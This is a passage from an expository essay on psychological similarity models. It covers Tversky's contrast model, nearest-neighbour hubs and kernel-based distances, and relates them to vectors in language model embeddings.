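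In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, Tversky, Rinott and Newman propose a way to measure how unevenly nearest neighbours are distributed among items. One counts how many items have each item as their nearest neighbour, then averages the squared counts. Suppose *fruit* is the nearest neighbour of *apple*, *orange*, *banana* and *grape*, and *apple* is the nearest neighbour of *fruit*. The counts are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives (16 + 1)/5 = 3.4. If each item were the nearest neighbour of exactly one other, the result would be 1.

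Word associations also have focal items, because people give a few words in response to a great many cues. Griffiths and colleagues connected words in their older vector space if their cosine was high enough, then compared each word's number of neighbours with its number in the human data. The correlation was 0.10 with cosine, 0.47 with the dot product and 0.49 with the topic model. Word frequency alone correlated more strongly with the human counts, at 0.53.

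Token embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so the limit on how many points can share a nearest neighbour on a line or plane does not prevent hubs. But many of those hubs are junk tokens, whereas the human focal items in these examples are category names and common words. Similar centrality scores in people and a model would therefore mean little unless the same words were central in both.

### Translating features into vectors

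The contrast between features and geometry is partly one of notation. If f is additive, we can give each object a vector with one entry per feature, equal to the square root of the feature's weight if the object has it and 0 otherwise. For objects a and b with vectors x and y, the dot product x · y is then f(A∩B). The whole contrast model becomes a dot product if each object also gets a second vector:

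u(a) = ((θ + α + β)x, −αf(A), 1)

v(b) = (y, 1, −βf(B))

u(a) · v(b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B) = S(a,b).

The asymmetry comes from using different vectors for the subject and the referent. A language model with separate input and output embeddings also has two vectors for each token, so its dot products could represent the same asymmetry, but training won't necessarily produce vectors that do.

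Simple dimensions can also be translated into features. Tversky represents tones that differ only in pitch as a chain of overlapping feature sets. For example, four tones could have the features {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. The first tone shares two features with the second, one with the third and none with the fourth, so overlap falls as the difference in pitch grows. Because all four tones have the same number of features, similarity in the contrast model is symmetric between any two of them if every feature has the same weight.

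In *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) defend geometry against a different objection, which is that Tversky and Gati's data conflict with the assumption that distances add up along a line. Jäkel and colleagues start from Roger Shepard's law, which says that the tendency to treat two things alike falls exponentially with distance, and derive a distance that doesn't add up in this way.

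One can see how this works by letting similarity be exp(−d), where d is an ordinary Euclidean distance. There are then vectors of length 1, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, whose dot products equal these similarities. The distance between two such vectors is

√(2 − 2exp(−d)).

For three points on a line, each 1 from the next, the new distance between neighbours is 1.12. The new distance between the two ends is 1.32, well below 2.25, the sum of the two neighbour distances. No new distance can exceed √2, or about 1.41, however far apart the original points are. The new distances still satisfy the triangle inequality, but they may fit ratings that contradict additive distances.

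The new distance is still symmetric, so it can't explain asymmetric judgments without item biases or separate vectors for the two roles. Shahbazi, Raizada and Edelman (2016) also explore the parallel between psychological similarity and kernels (functions that act as dot products in another space), but see a "deep rift" between the two.

A feature model and a vector model can often produce the same similarity scores, so a good fit by one doesn't rule out the other. Someone reading a neuron's token list still has a reason to prefer features, because a feature such as "drink" or "verb" can explain why a token is on the list, while a vector coordinate usually can't.
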